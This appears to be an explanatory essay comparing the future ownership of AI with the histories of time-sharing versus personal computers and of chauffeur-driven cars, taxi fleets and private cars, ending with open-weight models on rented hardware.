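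One user's virtual machine in Meta's Muse assistant had two virtual processors, about 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage, roughly the specification of a cheap laptop, according to XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026). Those figures describe only the workspace where the assistant keeps files and runs programs, which is the part of Muse that most resembles a personal computer. The AI model can run outside that workspace, on systems that Meta's users share.

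Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay places Meta's plans in the tradition of putting the power of supercomputers "in everyone's pockets and on our desks". Under the plan it describes, everyone will get a free version, and people who want more computing will buy it through a "dynamic auction mechanism". The price in an auction rises when other people want the same capacity, whereas the owner of a desktop computer pays no more to use it when demand is high.

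Meta does distribute some AI in Ahn's sense. On the same day as the essay, it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it made by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The licence lets people modify and redistribute the model, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The education writer Stephen Downes agrees with Zuckerberg that AI should be in people's hands but doesn't trust Meta to put it there, given the company's history of "consolidation and control".

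### Grosch's law

Most experts of the 1960s did not see the personal computer coming. Many expected computing to follow electricity into large central stations, and they had a rule of thumb to support them. In 1953 Herbert Grosch, an early computer specialist, proposed that a computer's power rises as the square of its cost:

P = kC²

where P is the number of operations a computer performs per second, C is its cost and k is a constant for machines of the same period. Suppose a $100,000 machine performs 10,000 operations per second. A machine that costs ten times as much would then be a hundred times as fast.

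| Purchase | Total cost | Operations per second | Operations per second for each dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small machine | $100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Ten small machines | $1 million | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| One large machine | $1 million | 1,000,000 | 1 |

A hundred firms that each needed a small machine would spend $10 million if they bought separately. Together they could get the same computing power from one large machine for $1 million. Sharing could also reduce idle time, so firms had a strong incentive to do it.

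Grosch's own example compared a person using a desk calculator, at about four cents per multiplication, with a big computer that could do a million multiplications in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes the passage and examines the evidence for Grosch's law. Kenneth Knight's data on computers from 1953 to 1961 come close to the law over the whole period, but not within individual years. For later years, the public data are too sparse to settle whether larger machines remained better value.

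The law may also have been partly true because manufacturers believed it. In *Grosch's Law Revisited*, a Computerwoche column from around the mid-1970s, Grosch recalled plotting the original points on scrap paper, with some costs that were "the wildest kind of guesswork". He also conceded that companies used the law to set prices, which made it partly self-fulfilling. If a manufacturer charges twice as much for a machine that is four times as fast, its prices will fit the law whatever the machines cost to build.

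### Greenberger's information utility

Small customers could benefit from a large computer only if they could share it conveniently. Until the early 1960s, programmers handed in their jobs and came back later for the results. Time-sharing, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated in November 1961, let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. The computer switched among their programs so quickly that each person seemed to have it to themselves, and when one person stopped to think, it ran the others' programs.

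Martin Greenberger, a professor of industrial management at MIT, saw a new industry beginning. His essay for *The Atlantic*, *The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964), compared computing to electric power because both can serve almost any purpose. Three cents kept a large light bulb burning all night or bought about 30,000 additions on a large computer, leaving out overheads. A computing utility would also have to pay for enough machinery to meet demand in its busiest hour, as Insull had in Chicago.

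Greenberger named three ways in which the comparison with electricity fell short:

- Anyone can flip a light switch, but computers were complicated and far away from most potential users.
- Electrical appliances do particular jobs and only draw power from the supply, whereas a general-purpose computer did nearly all the work itself and used its terminals for little more than input and output.
- Electricity is the same for everyone and needs no guidance from the customer, while people steer a computation as it goes along, in a two-way dialogue with the machine.

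Greenberger expected the first two differences to shrink. He thought the three together made it uncertain how information utilities would develop, but did not rule them out. The differences look more serious in hindsight. Unlike an electric lamp, which needs power from elsewhere, a personal computer can do its own computing. It also suits the dialogue Greenberger described, because someone who changes a figure to see the effect gains a lot from an immediate answer.

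The utilities could use existing telephone lines, so Greenberger saw less reason than in electricity to grant one company a monopoly. But they would also need huge programming systems, and it would be wasteful for many companies to write their own. He thought a regulated monopoly might prove best, and that if private companies ran the industry instead, "one or two firms of giant proportions" would probably dominate it. The argument for central AI relies on training costs in much the same way as Greenberger's relied on programming costs.

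Much of what Greenberger predicted for computing came true, including electronic payment cards, shopping from home and automated stock exchanges. He also predicted that a utility would earn money twice, by processing a sale and then by selling the data about it. He thought interactive online services might be as common as the telephone by 2000, which wasn't far off. But by then most people reached those services from computers they owned.

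### The boom in time-sharing

Early prices made sharing a computer look like the clear choice. In the mid-1960s, Time magazine reported that a company could get 25 hours a month on a General Electric (GE) computer for $350, while renting the whole machine cost $13,000 a month. At that rate, renting the whole machine was cheaper only for a firm that used more than about 930 hours a month, enough to keep six people at terminals full time. Experts told the magazine that time-sharing would account for at least half of a $5 billion computer business by 1970.

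History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* collects other forecasts from the late 1960s that were just as confident. IBM, which made about three-quarters of all computers sold, believed time-sharing would represent 30% of the market. GE projected that 75% of all computers would support it by 1970. *Business Week* expected time-sharing sales to grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion within five years.

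GE's managers also expected that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own generating plant. The management writer Peter Drucker had made almost the same prediction in *The Manager and the Moron* (1967). He expected this within 20 years, except at institutions with extraordinary needs, such as MIT, just as steel mills still generated their own power.

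Thomas Watson of IBM is often quoted as saying in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a record of it, and the IEEE Computer Society calls the remark "probably apocryphal". Freakonomics cites an IBM explanation that the quote comes from a misunderstanding of what Thomas Watson Jr. said at a stockholders' meeting in 1953. He described showing the plans for one model, the IBM 701, to some 20 organisations. IBM had expected five orders and received 18.

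Time-sharing became a substantial business. Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2008), in *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985*, estimated that, after allowing for changes in prices and national income, computer shipments grew by about 20% a year before the industry appeared and about 11% a year from 1965 to 1978. Some customers probably bought time on a shared computer instead of buying their own, though Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz acknowledge that the slowdown could have had another cause.

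The business was also fragile. In the recession of 1970 firms cut their spending on computer services much as they cut travel. University Computing had centres in 30 states and a dozen countries, but its share price fell from $186 to $17, according to *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Software as a Service* (Campbell-Kelly, 2009). Telephone charges also made time-sharing unprofitable for customers more than about a hundred miles from the computer. Even so, the industry recovered and grew through the 1970s. GE sold most of its computer business in 1970 but kept its time-sharing division in the United States and Canada, turning down as much as $200 million for it even though it had never made a profit.

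### What broke the forecast

While GE and its rivals competed over large computers, 91 new companies introduced minicomputers between 1968 and 1972. These machines were small and cheap enough for a laboratory or a single department. After 1971, manufacturers could put a computer's central processor on one chip, the microprocessor, and make it in huge numbers, so small computers became cheaper much faster than Grosch's law implied. From the mid-1980s, systems based on microprocessors also began to replace the older kinds of large computer, as the engineer Gordon Bell describes in *Bell's Law of Computer Classes* (2007).

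In a 1970s column, Grosch objected that a $5,000 minicomputer soon runs out of numbers to work on, and that once its owner has added disks, memory, a printer and software, the system costs "a surprising amount". The objection was reasonable at the time, but disks, memory and printers became cheap too.

Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) reports that Grosch's law seemed to hold within groups of computers of similar size and power, but not between groups. A large mainframe could be better value than a small mainframe, but not necessarily better value than a desktop machine. Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) concludes that computing had no economies of scale at all. If so, a dollar bought as much computing on a small machine as on a large one, and the choice between them depended on other costs and on who wanted control.

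By the early 1980s time-sharing cost $10 to $20 an hour, and a regular user might spend $300 a month. Campbell-Kelly calculates that a personal computer paid for itself in well under a year. The comparison is simple. Buying is cheaper than renting when

M/L < h × f

where M is the price of the machine, L is its life in months, h is the number of hours of use per month and f is the hourly fee. Suppose a personal computer costs $2,500 and lasts three years, or about $70 a month. At a fee of $15 an hour, it is the cheaper choice for anyone who uses a computer for more than about five hours a month. For a customer of GE in the 1960s, the figure was about 930 hours.

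The personal computer won even though it was nearly always idle. At $15 an hour, $300 a month buys 20 hours of computer time, and a private machine used that much has a load factor of about 3%. Insull would have considered this very wasteful, but idle capacity is expensive only if the machine is, and owners didn't mind leaving a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment unused all night. If the hardware for a good AI model becomes cheap enough, the low load factor of a home machine will matter just as little.

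Spreadsheets gave businesses a reason to buy personal computers. A spreadsheet recalculates a whole table when its user changes one figure, so a manager can try dozens of budgets in an afternoon. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale for the Apple II in 1979. People often cite its success as an example of what users invent when they own their machines. But according to Campbell-Kelly, central time-sharing services already offered financial analysis programs that resembled early spreadsheets, along with some of the first email systems. The personal computer's advantage was that its owner could use such a program all day, with an instant response and no hourly fee.

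The personal computer also moved control within companies. Most large firms had a mainframe on their own premises, and a data-processing department decided whose work it did and when. A sales manager who wanted a new report had to join the queue. A personal computer was cheap enough for the manager to buy from the sales department's own budget. Ahn's comparison with the mainframe tends to obscure the fact that a company with its own mainframe already controlled its computing, even if most of its employees did not. The closer precedent for today's AI services is the time-sharing company, which ran computers for other firms.

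Hobbyists wanted computers before businesses had much use for small ones. Technics History's *Interactive Computing* (2025) describes two people who connected Bay Area activists to the early personal computer industry. Lee Felsenstein worked on Community Memory, an electronic bulletin board with public terminals, and later designed computer hardware. Bob Albrecht ran the People's Computer Company in Menlo Park, where anyone could walk in and use a computer, and became a publisher in the new industry. Both began by giving the public access to shared computers, since hardly anyone could afford to own one then.

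The personal computer distributed ownership of hardware but not of software. By the 1990s most personal computers ran Microsoft's operating system, and their owners couldn't see or change how it worked. But their copies would keep running if Microsoft released a worse version or raised its prices, much as an owner's copy of an open-weight model would.

### Central computing returns

The time-sharing industry collapsed in 1983 and 1984, but central computing came back as the cloud, in which companies rent out computing and software over the internet. An early success was Salesforce, which started in 1999 and let sales staff keep track of customers through an online service, so their employer didn't have to install or maintain anything. Several earlier companies had tried to rent out business software this way and failed, partly because connections were too slow.

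The costs that had favoured the personal computer had changed. Hardware kept getting cheaper, but firms had to spend more and more on security, upgrades and the staff to look after their systems. Communication, once so expensive that time-sharing over long distances failed, now cost almost nothing. In 2009 Campbell-Kelly attributed the revival of centralised computing to these changes, and warned that another fall in the cost of running one's own systems could reverse it.

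Cloud data centres contain vast numbers of machines built around microprocessors, the same kind of chip that had made small computers cheap. According to The Shape of Code, large systems of this type save money through bulk discounts and by spreading fixed costs over many machines. The savings no longer come from building one enormous computer, so Grosch's law had little to do with the cloud's success. AI data centres save money in the same ways, and also by processing requests in batches.

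Nicholas Carr, a technology writer, argued in 2005 that computing was fated to become a utility like electricity. Many large technology companies found the idea laughable. In 2015, on the blog Rough Type, Carr admitted to several mistakes but judged the forecast "fundamentally on target". GE's managers had made a similar forecast in the late 1960s, expecting it to come true within a couple of decades, but by then private computers were becoming common. Their forecast took about 40 years to come partly true.

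The shift to distributed ownership that came with the personal computer has been only partly reversed. People own more computers than ever, counting phones, but use them to reach programs and files that companies control. For example, the provider of an online word processor can change the program overnight, even though the user owns the laptop. Some work was always done centrally. The payroll company ADP began processing other firms' wages in 1949 and, by 2009, prepared the pay of one in six American workers.

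People who expect distributed ownership of AI can therefore point to personal computing in 1984, while those who expect central ownership can point to the cloud. Customers moved both times when the relative costs of buying a machine, maintaining it and connecting to someone else's changed. Those costs won't necessarily move in the same direction for AI as they did for computers.

### Larger models and smaller computers

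Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, compared AI in a June 2025 talk to computing in the 1960s, when people used expensive central machines through time-sharing. Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* (2025) summarises the talk. If AI follows the same course, cheap private machines should come next.

Barak would welcome that but gives a reason to doubt it. Computers were getting smaller in the 1970s, whereas frontier AI systems are getting larger because developers have found that models improve when trained with more computing power, data and electricity. Barak fears that the few organisations able to afford such systems could capture all the economic value they produce. Barak also notes that the United States has fallen behind in open-weight models and that closed models face growing restrictions. Still, Barak doesn't regard central control as inevitable, and thinks that people,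 institutions and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency for the sake of individual autonomy. Unlike Ahn, who forecasts what will happen, Barak argues for what people should choose.

Barak is right about the frontier, but the largest computers also became more powerful throughout the 1980s, and this did little to help time-sharing. A personal computer only had to be powerful enough to run a spreadsheet, and machines that could do this kept getting cheaper. AI shows the same two trends, since developers can use their largest models to train much smaller ones, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. People can use a model that runs on an affordable machine for any fixed task it does well enough, even if larger models are more capable.

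For some tasks, how good a model someone needs depends on what other people use. In his essay, Zuckerberg imagines a court in which only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, and argues that justice would improve if everyone had one. PPC Land objects that he overlooks the case in between, where everyone has access but some have much more than others. Planning a household budget doesn't get harder when a bank buys a better model, but a tenant in a dispute with a landlord would want a lawyer at least as good as the landlord's. A model that runs on the tenant's laptop may not be enough if the landlord can rent the best one available.

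## The automobile: forecasts that assumed chauffeurs and fleets

People have argued about who would own cars since the 1890s, so cars give a longer record of ownership forecasts than computers do. Many early observers thought a car would need a paid driver, as a carriage did, so only the rich would keep one. A group of New York investors planned to own the cars themselves and sell rides. By the 1920s most American cars belonged to the people who drove them. Around 2017 some forecasters began to predict that driverless fleets would soon make private ownership pointless.

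### The forecast of one million cars

Popular histories attribute a famously bad forecast to Gottlieb Daimler, a German pioneer of the petrol car. In the version on the visitor website Stuttgart Tourist, he supposes that the world will never want more than a million motor vehicles, "if only for lack of available chauffeurs".

The remark has no known source. Stuttgart Tourist gives no date or document for it, and no speech, letter or interview containing it has surfaced in English or German. The same page quotes Kaiser Wilhelm II calling the car a passing phenomenon, also without a source. In *10 really bad business / tech predictions*, Phan (2022) looked for the originals of famous bad predictions and found that many have no source either. People repeat Daimler's supposed forecast of a million cars, like Thomas Watson's of five computers, because it makes a neat story.

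If Daimler did make the forecast, it was bolder than it now sounds. He died on 6 March 1900, according to museum-digital's *Gottlieb Daimler (1834-1900)*. The United States had about 8,000 cars that year, and a million would have been 125 times as many.

The reason given for the limit makes sense only if people keep cars as they kept carriages. Wells (2007), in *The Road to the Model T*, calls the Americans who thought this way "horse-minded". They expected motor vehicles to take over the work of horses and to belong to the same sort of owner. A family with a carriage employed a coachman, so a family with a car would employ someone to drive and mend it, and the number of cars could not exceed the number of people trained to do that job.

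Some forecasts at the time were much closer to what happened. Wells describes a small group of optimists who thought every American family would own a fast, comfortable and very cheap car and drive it on government-funded roads to new suburbs. Wells pieced this vision together from several writers, and only a handful of people held all of it.

The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) gives the number of cars registered in the United States:

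| Year | Registered cars |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 |
| 1907 | 140,300 |
| 1910 | 458,377 |
| 1913 | 1,190,393 |
| 1916 | 3,367,889 |
| 1920 | 8,131,522 |
| 1929 | 23,120,897 |

The agency relied mainly on state records and filled the gaps with estimates, so the early figures are less exact than they look. Cain's *Motor vehicle registrations, by vehicle type* gives the same series in rounded form, so it is not an independent check. But no plausible error would change the overall pattern. The number of cars doubled about every two years between 1907 and 1916, and the United States alone passed Daimler's supposed world limit in 1913.

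People kept predicting limits on the number of vehicles. In 1921 one investment adviser thought the country would not have more than 12 million motor vehicles until they could run on coal dust or some other cheap fuel. A Cleveland banker put the limit at 20 million, the number of families who could afford a vehicle, assuming that each would want only one. The United States passed 12 million vehicles in 1922 and 20 million in 1925, counting trucks and buses.

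### Owners who depended on their chauffeurs

The first motorists of the 1890s mostly drove themselves. They enjoyed the journey as much as the arrival and expected to make repairs at the roadside, according to *’Much of the horror of motoring is centred on the chauffeur’* (Horner, 2021). Later buyers were richer and less mechanically skilled, and they hired drivers. Around 1908 most car owners in New York State had a chauffeur, according to Atlas Obscura's *The Insolent Chauffeurs of America’s Early Automobile Era*. The Henry Ford's *Chauffeur with 1914 Renault Limousine* explains that an owner needed mechanical skill or an employee who had it. Someone who looked only at wealthy New Yorkers would have had good reason to think that owning a car meant employing a chauffeur.

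A shortage of trainable people was unlikely to stop the spread of cars. Horner describes a country doctor in Devon who bought a car in 1907 and whose coachman became a chauffeur after "three short days" of instruction. Around 1903 a Major Matson trained a 14-year-old boot boy and paid him 5 shillings a week. Older servants could be harder to retrain. At a London school run by a man from the Daimler company, the instructor said coachmen over thirty would never make engineers, because "their hearts are with the horses". Young men from bicycle workshops usually did better.

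Wages were a more serious obstacle. According to a 1906 handbook for chauffeurs, a qualified chauffeur should earn at least 30 shillings a week, or £78 a year. The owner usually provided food, lodging and a uniform as well. Most households could never have paid that, however cheap cars became.

By 1911 the United States had 100,000 chauffeurs and 450,000 cars, according to Atlas Obscura. That number of cars is closer to the official count for 1910 than to the one for 1911, which was 619,000. On either count, more than three-quarters of American cars had no chauffeur, even if every chauffeur looked after a different one. The forecast's assumption that cars would need chauffeurs had therefore failed before the country had a million cars.

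While this arrangement lasted, the employer legally owned the car, but the chauffeur knew how it worked and often decided where to keep it. Some chauffeurs took friends out in the car at night or used it as an unofficial taxi. Many demanded that the garage give them 10% of what the employer paid it. If a garage refused, the chauffeur could damage the car and blame the garage, and the employer would take the car elsewhere. Coachmen had taken commissions too, but their employers knew about horses and understood what was going on. Car owners feared that their chauffeurs were fooling them but could not easily tell.

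In 1905 a chauffeur in Hertfordshire took out a car owned by Hildebrand Harmsworth, a member of the newspaper family, and killed a four-year-old boy. The chauffeur hid the accident and tried to agree on a false story with the passengers. Harmsworth knew nothing about it and offered a reward for information. The court sentenced the chauffeur to six months' hard labour, and Harmsworth was not blamed.

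Newspapers and magazines eagerly publicized such cases. Horner concludes that the arrogant chauffeur was rarer than wealthy writers implied, and chauffeurs had complaints too. One caught pleurisy after waiting for hours in the cold for Lord Farquhar, who on another evening forgot the car was there and took a cab home.

The "chauffeur problem" had largely faded by about 1914. New laws restricted what chauffeurs could do, garages watched them more closely, and motoring clubs offered repairs that owners could trust. The historian Kevin Borg adds that knowledge of cars spread as cars became more common, and more quickly once the American army adopted motor vehicles in the First World War. John Lienhard, of the University of Houston, thinks computer specialists are in the same position as those chauffeurs and will keep their power only until other people learn what they know.

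Lienhard's comparison fits part of the work of running a private AI system. People can learn to install a model, update the software and limit what an agent may do, or pay any of several local firms to do it. But nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading the billions of numbers in its weights, whereas a driver could learn to hear when an engine was misfiring. Owners of AI systems might therefore depend on specialists for longer than car owners did.

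### The Electric Vehicle Company

Leasing cars instead of selling them had a serious trial in New York. In March 1897, two Philadelphia inventors, Henry Morris and Pedro Salom, started a cab service there with 12 of their battery-powered Electrobats. They chose to lease the cars by the month or by the ride, as Klein recounts in *The forgotten history of New York's first electric taxi fleet*, so customers did not have to drive, charge or repair anything. A ride for two passengers cost a dollar for the first two miles and 50 cents for each further mile. Shoppers could keep a cab waiting for a dollar an hour.

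Charging a lead battery took hours, so the company swapped batteries instead. In a former ice-skating rink on Broadway, hydraulic machinery moved each cab into position, and an overhead crane pulled out the 1,250-pound battery and put in a charged one. The swap took three minutes, less than it took to change a team of horses. A cab could go about 25 miles on a charge, but an engineer at Chicago Edison reported in 1899 that cabs averaged only seven miles between swaps, because the staff changed the battery every time a cab came back.

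Business records and the trade press of the period show roughly how much people used the cabs. *Visions of Transportation* (Kirsch and Mom 2002) gives figures for one June in the late 1890s. The station took 632 telephone calls, between 12 and 32 a day, and the cabs carried 1,580 passengers over 4,400 miles. If each call led to one trip, each cab made between 1.2 and 3.2 trips a day, which implies a fleet of about ten. Each cab therefore covered only about 15 miles a day, or less than two hours of driving at 8 miles an hour.

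Kirsch and Mom estimate that the month's fares came to between $1,080 and $1,580. They doubt that this put the service on the "paying basis" the company announced, but think it could have made a profit if a hundred cabs had shared the cost of the station. Samuel Insull was using the same reasoning in Chicago at the time. But the cabs had a poor load factor because they sat idle for most of the day, much as private cars do.

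Isaac Rice, who headed a battery manufacturer, bought the cab business in 1897 and put it into a new holding company, the Electric Vehicle Company. By 1899 it had more than a hundred cabs in New York. It then attracted William Whitney, a financier who had successfully electrified the city's streetcars. His group took control, bought the battery manufacturer too, and set out to offer the same service across the country.

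The plan was for one large company to supply road transport in each city, as investors like Whitney had done with streetcars. The magazine *Horseless Age* reported in May 1899 on electric vehicle companies "for every State and Territory" and on a $200 million enterprise. According to Kirsch and Mom, the owners wanted cabs and streetcars to work together as a single electric transport service in each city. An unsigned report from 1900, kept among Thomas Edison's papers, says that streetcar companies feared the automobile at first but came to see it as "a feeder for the street railway". Whitney also acquired the Selden patent, a claim to the basic design of the petrol car. If the patent had held up, the company would have controlled both of the main technologies, electric and petrol, and anyone who wanted their own car would have had to deal with the company.

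Estimates of the fleet's size vary widely. Popular accounts often mention 2,000 vehicles, and the trade press of 1899 reported plans for 12,000 and orders for 4,200. Kirsch and Mom estimate about 850 at the start of the twentieth century. Their total combines a contemporary estimate of 650 in New York, Boston and Washington, 109 in Chicago, and an allowance of about 90 for Philadelphia and other cities. Theirs is the best figure because it counts vehicles in service, not those planned or ordered. Even 850 was a lot when the whole country had 8,000 cars.

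The expansion went wrong almost at once. In 1899 the *New York Herald* reported that the company had obtained a loan by fraud, and its share price fell. *Horseless Age* campaigned against what it called the "Lead Cab Trust". The services outside New York were badly run and soon closed, and by 1902 the company was short of money.

The New York cabs lasted much longer, under a related company managed by Richard Meade. Its drivers went on strike in 1906. In 1907 a fire destroyed much of the fleet, and the parent company went bankrupt during a national financial panic. That same year a businessman named Harry Allen imported 65 petrol cabs from France, and within a year he had 700. Meade also turned to imported petrol cabs and withdrew the last of the electric ones in 1912.

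### Why the electric cabs failed

In a 1955 article, the historian John Rae called the cab fleets an "illuminating example of business failure" and blamed bad judgement, above all the choice of electric power. Most historians who wrote about the company over the next forty years agreed, and one said it had backed "the wrong horse".

Much of the evidence supports this. The batteries wore out quickly, and Kirsch and Mom accept that the company had little chance of lasting profits before a better battery arrived in 1902. A former industry executive remembered that the tyres lasted two or three hundred miles, which at 15 miles a day means replacing them every two or three weeks. Meade, who had run both kinds of cab, found petrol cabs lighter and easier to control. He saw accident and damage claims against the company fall as it retired the electric cabs, although insurers had expected claims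 to rise because petrol cabs were faster. However, Meade blamed part of the difference on the electric cabs' solid tyres, which skidded badly. European electric cabs of the time had air-filled tyres.

Gijs Mom and David Kirsch argue that Rae's account leaves out the bigger change. The Electric Vehicle Company sold transport as a service, like a railway, while the makers of petrol cars sold a product that customers took home and ran themselves. Mom and Kirsch see the company's collapse as also the victory of a "decentralized, product-centered view of mobility". The automobile historian Dan Albert, quoted by Klein, blames the company's failure on "the shadiness of the wheeler-dealers behind it" rather than on the technology or the business model.

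Cab companies' switch to petrol is a good test of Rae's explanation. If electric power had been the only problem, petrol fleets should have done well. They drove out the electric cabs, but they struggled too. *Horseless Age* claimed in 1908 that average takings per cab had fallen by half as the novelty wore off and more cabs appeared. In Paris and Berlin, many new petrol cab firms failed because their vehicles kept breaking down. Electric vehicles did well in some fleets, and many city delivery firms used electric trucks into the 1920s.

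Rae therefore explains why electric cabs lost to petrol cabs, and Kirsch and Mom come closer to explaining why most motorists ended up with a car of their own. But their account makes cabs and private cars sound more like direct rivals than they were. Wells shows that early buyers of petrol cars mostly wanted them for pleasure, especially for long drives in the country. An electric cab could take someone to the theatre but not on a tour of the countryside. No cab company offered such tours, so most people who bought a touring car had not chosen it over a cab.

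Private cars also did not end transport as a service. Streetcar ridership in American cities peaked at 14.5 billion passengers in 1917, according to *Putting the Car Before the Horse* (2024). Americans already had 4.7 million cars by then. Car ownership and shared transport grew together for at least twenty years after Morris and Salom began, because each was better at some things.

### How ordinary households came to run a car

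Price mattered most. Ford introduced the Model T at $850 in 1908 and had cut the price of the touring version to $298 by 1923. Other manufacturers had sold cheap cars before the Model T. Oldsmobile sold 4,000 of its runabouts, a small two-seater, in one year in the early 1900s, and farmers in the Midwest could buy a "high-wheeler", essentially a farm wagon with an engine, for as little as $250. These shook so badly that their nuts came loose, but they could do the work of a horse.

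A lower price helped far more if the owner could do without a chauffeur. Suppose a car lasts five years and a chauffeur costs $400 a year, close to the British wage of 30 shillings a week. Leaving out fuel and repairs, the yearly cost is:

| Who drives | Car at $850 | Car at $298 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | $170 | $60 | 65% |
| A chauffeur | $570 | $460 | 19% |

Even a free car would have cost $400 a year with a chauffeur. Mass production could create a mass market only because owners were willing to drive themselves, and the larger market in turn gave everyone a reason to make driving easier. Manufacturers also began working with lenders, so by the 1920s buyers could pay in installments.

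Starting the engine was one of the jobs owners gladly left to a chauffeur. To start an early petrol car, the driver had to turn a heavy crank that could kick back and break an arm. Cadillac fitted an electric starter to its 1912 models, and other makers followed. A starter needs a durable battery, and Kirsch and Mom note that the batteries of around 1900 would have been as unsuitable for starting a petrol engine as they were for driving a cab. Better batteries came too late to save the cab company, but they later made competing petrol cars easier to use.

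Petrol was also easy to distribute. Before filling stations existed, garages sold it in metal cans, according to FenderBender's *YesterWreck*. A driver could carry a spare can and refuel away from a garage. An electric car had to return to a charging station after about 25 miles, and an early steam car needed pure water every 20 or 30 miles. So petrol cars could spread into the countryside before anyone had built a network to serve them.

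Garages also washed and repaired cars, and some rented out space by the hour where chauffeurs could work on their employers' cars. Private owners could buy the help they needed from many small businesses, none of which owned the car or could stop them from using it.

Car owners could not buy the roads they drove on. A writer in *The Independent* said in 1903 that American roads "put our civilization to shame", and another warned motorists to expect two deep ruts with a stony ridge between them. European cars sat too low for such roads. Wells argues that historians have paid too much attention to the Model T's price and too little to its design, which combined low weight with enough power and toughness for bad roads. The car suited farmers who wanted something better than a horse as well as motorists who wanted speed.

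Governments then improved the roads. President Woodrow Wilson used the First World War to justify a large road-building programme, and in the 1920s engineers and planners began to rebuild cities around the car. *Putting the Car Before the Horse* stresses that the public, including people who did not drive, bore much of the cost. Private car ownership spread with the help of a vast network of shared public roads.

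### Many owners and few manufacturers

While ownership spread, manufacturing became concentrated. In 1899 thirty American firms made 2,500 vehicles. In 1909 nearly fifty firms made high-wheelers, just one type of car. By 1923 Ford was making about 2.1 million cars a year, almost 55% of the country's output, and Americans had 13 million cars on the road. Large-scale production drove both trends. Ford could sell cars cheaply enough for ordinary households only because it made so many, and small manufacturers could not match its costs.

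Concentration of this kind gave Ford much less power over motorists than Whitney's plan would have given the Electric Vehicle Company. Once Ford had sold a Model T, it could not switch the car off, change how it worked or raise the price of a journey, because the car had no connection to the factory. If a new model was worse, owners could keep the old one. Whitney's customers would have paid for every ride at whatever price the company set. The Selden patent did not give anyone a monopoly either. Ford refused to pay for a licence and won on appeal in 1911.

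Michael Ahn expects something similar in AI, with a few developers training the models and many people owning copies. But Ford received money for every car it made, which gave it a reason to put more cars into private hands. A developer that publishes a model's weights earns nothing when someone copies the file, and may lose a subscriber. For AI to spread as cars did, companies would need to profit from selling machines or copies, or have some other reason to give models away.

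Hiring survived as a smaller business for people with particular needs. In 1926, when private cars were becoming more common, the London company Daimler Hire had a large fleet of luxury cars. Its customers included foreign visitors who had left their cars at home, and motorists whose own cars were not smart enough for an important occasion, according to Commercial Motor's *A Luxurious Hire Service*. The company took care to provide cars that did not look hired.

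### Driverless fleets

Ninety years later, the company that had grown out of Daimler's workshop was planning for a future in which customers might not buy cars. In September 2015 its chief executive, Dieter Zetsche, called on-demand driverless limousines "a concrete development goal" (The Register, *Mercedes mulls driverless limo future*, 2015). The company would own the cars and charge well-off customers a subscription and an hourly fee, which would give it some protection if fewer people bought cars.

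The boldest forecast came in 2017 from RethinkX, a think tank. It predicted that fleets of driverless electric cars would provide 95% of Americans' passenger miles by road within ten years of regulators approving driverless cars, which it expected to mean by 2030. Hardly anyone would still drive their own car, because a ride would cost so much less.

The argument applied Insull's load factor to cars. Suppose a household spends $6,000 a year on a car and drives it 10,000 miles, which comes to 60 cents a mile. A driverless taxi might cost $15,000 a year, because it wears out faster and needs cleaning and supervision. If it carries passengers for 50,000 miles, each mile costs 30 cents. An ordinary taxi can't offer that price because somebody has to pay the driver.

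Whether a taxi costs less than owning a car depends on how busy the taxi is. If most people want to travel at 8 a.m. and 5:30 p.m., the fleet needs enough cars for those hours, and many will stand idle in between. At 20,000 paid miles a year, the same taxi costs 75 cents a mile, more than the household's own car. Fleets therefore have their best chance in dense cities, where people travel at all hours and parking is expensive, and their worst in the countryside, where a taxi may have to drive a long way empty to reach its next passenger.

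Carmakers shared some of RethinkX's enthusiasm. In 2019, BMW and Daimler combined their car-sharing, ride-hailing, parking and charging services, which had about 60 million active customers. According to BMW Group, Harald Krüger, then BMW's chief executive, expected these services to merge into one, with electric, self-driving fleets that would charge and park themselves.

Later that year, Daimler cut back its spending on self-driving passenger cars, and Zetsche's successor, Ola Källenius, said the technology would go into trucks first. A spokesman told Fortune (2019) that the reasons were safety and a realisation that self-driving cars would not be ready for cities for some time. Ford had already dropped a plan to put cars without steering wheels on the road by 2021.

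As of late 2026, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and several competitors carry paying passengers in driverless cars in a number of cities. Their fleets are still tiny compared with the number of private cars, and Americans still make most of their trips in cars their households own. RethinkX's deadline is about three years away. To meet its forecast, robotaxis would have to go from a very small share of passenger miles to 95% in that time, which would be far faster than the spread of the Model T.

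People may keep buying cars even if driverless ones become cheap and reliable everywhere. A manufacturer can sell the same technology to a household, which would then have a chauffeur without paying a wage. The car could take one parent to work, come home, and drive the children to school, so a household that used to need two cars might get by with one. Some families would still pay extra to have a car outside the door at any hour, with the child seats already fitted.

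## Positions in between: open models, rented machines and many shareholders

One company usually owns a robotaxi, runs it and sets the fare. These roles are easier to separate with AI. People can choose a model with public weights and rent the machines that run it, or they can own shares in a central company that keeps both the model and the machines.

### Public weights on rented chips

The strongest open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

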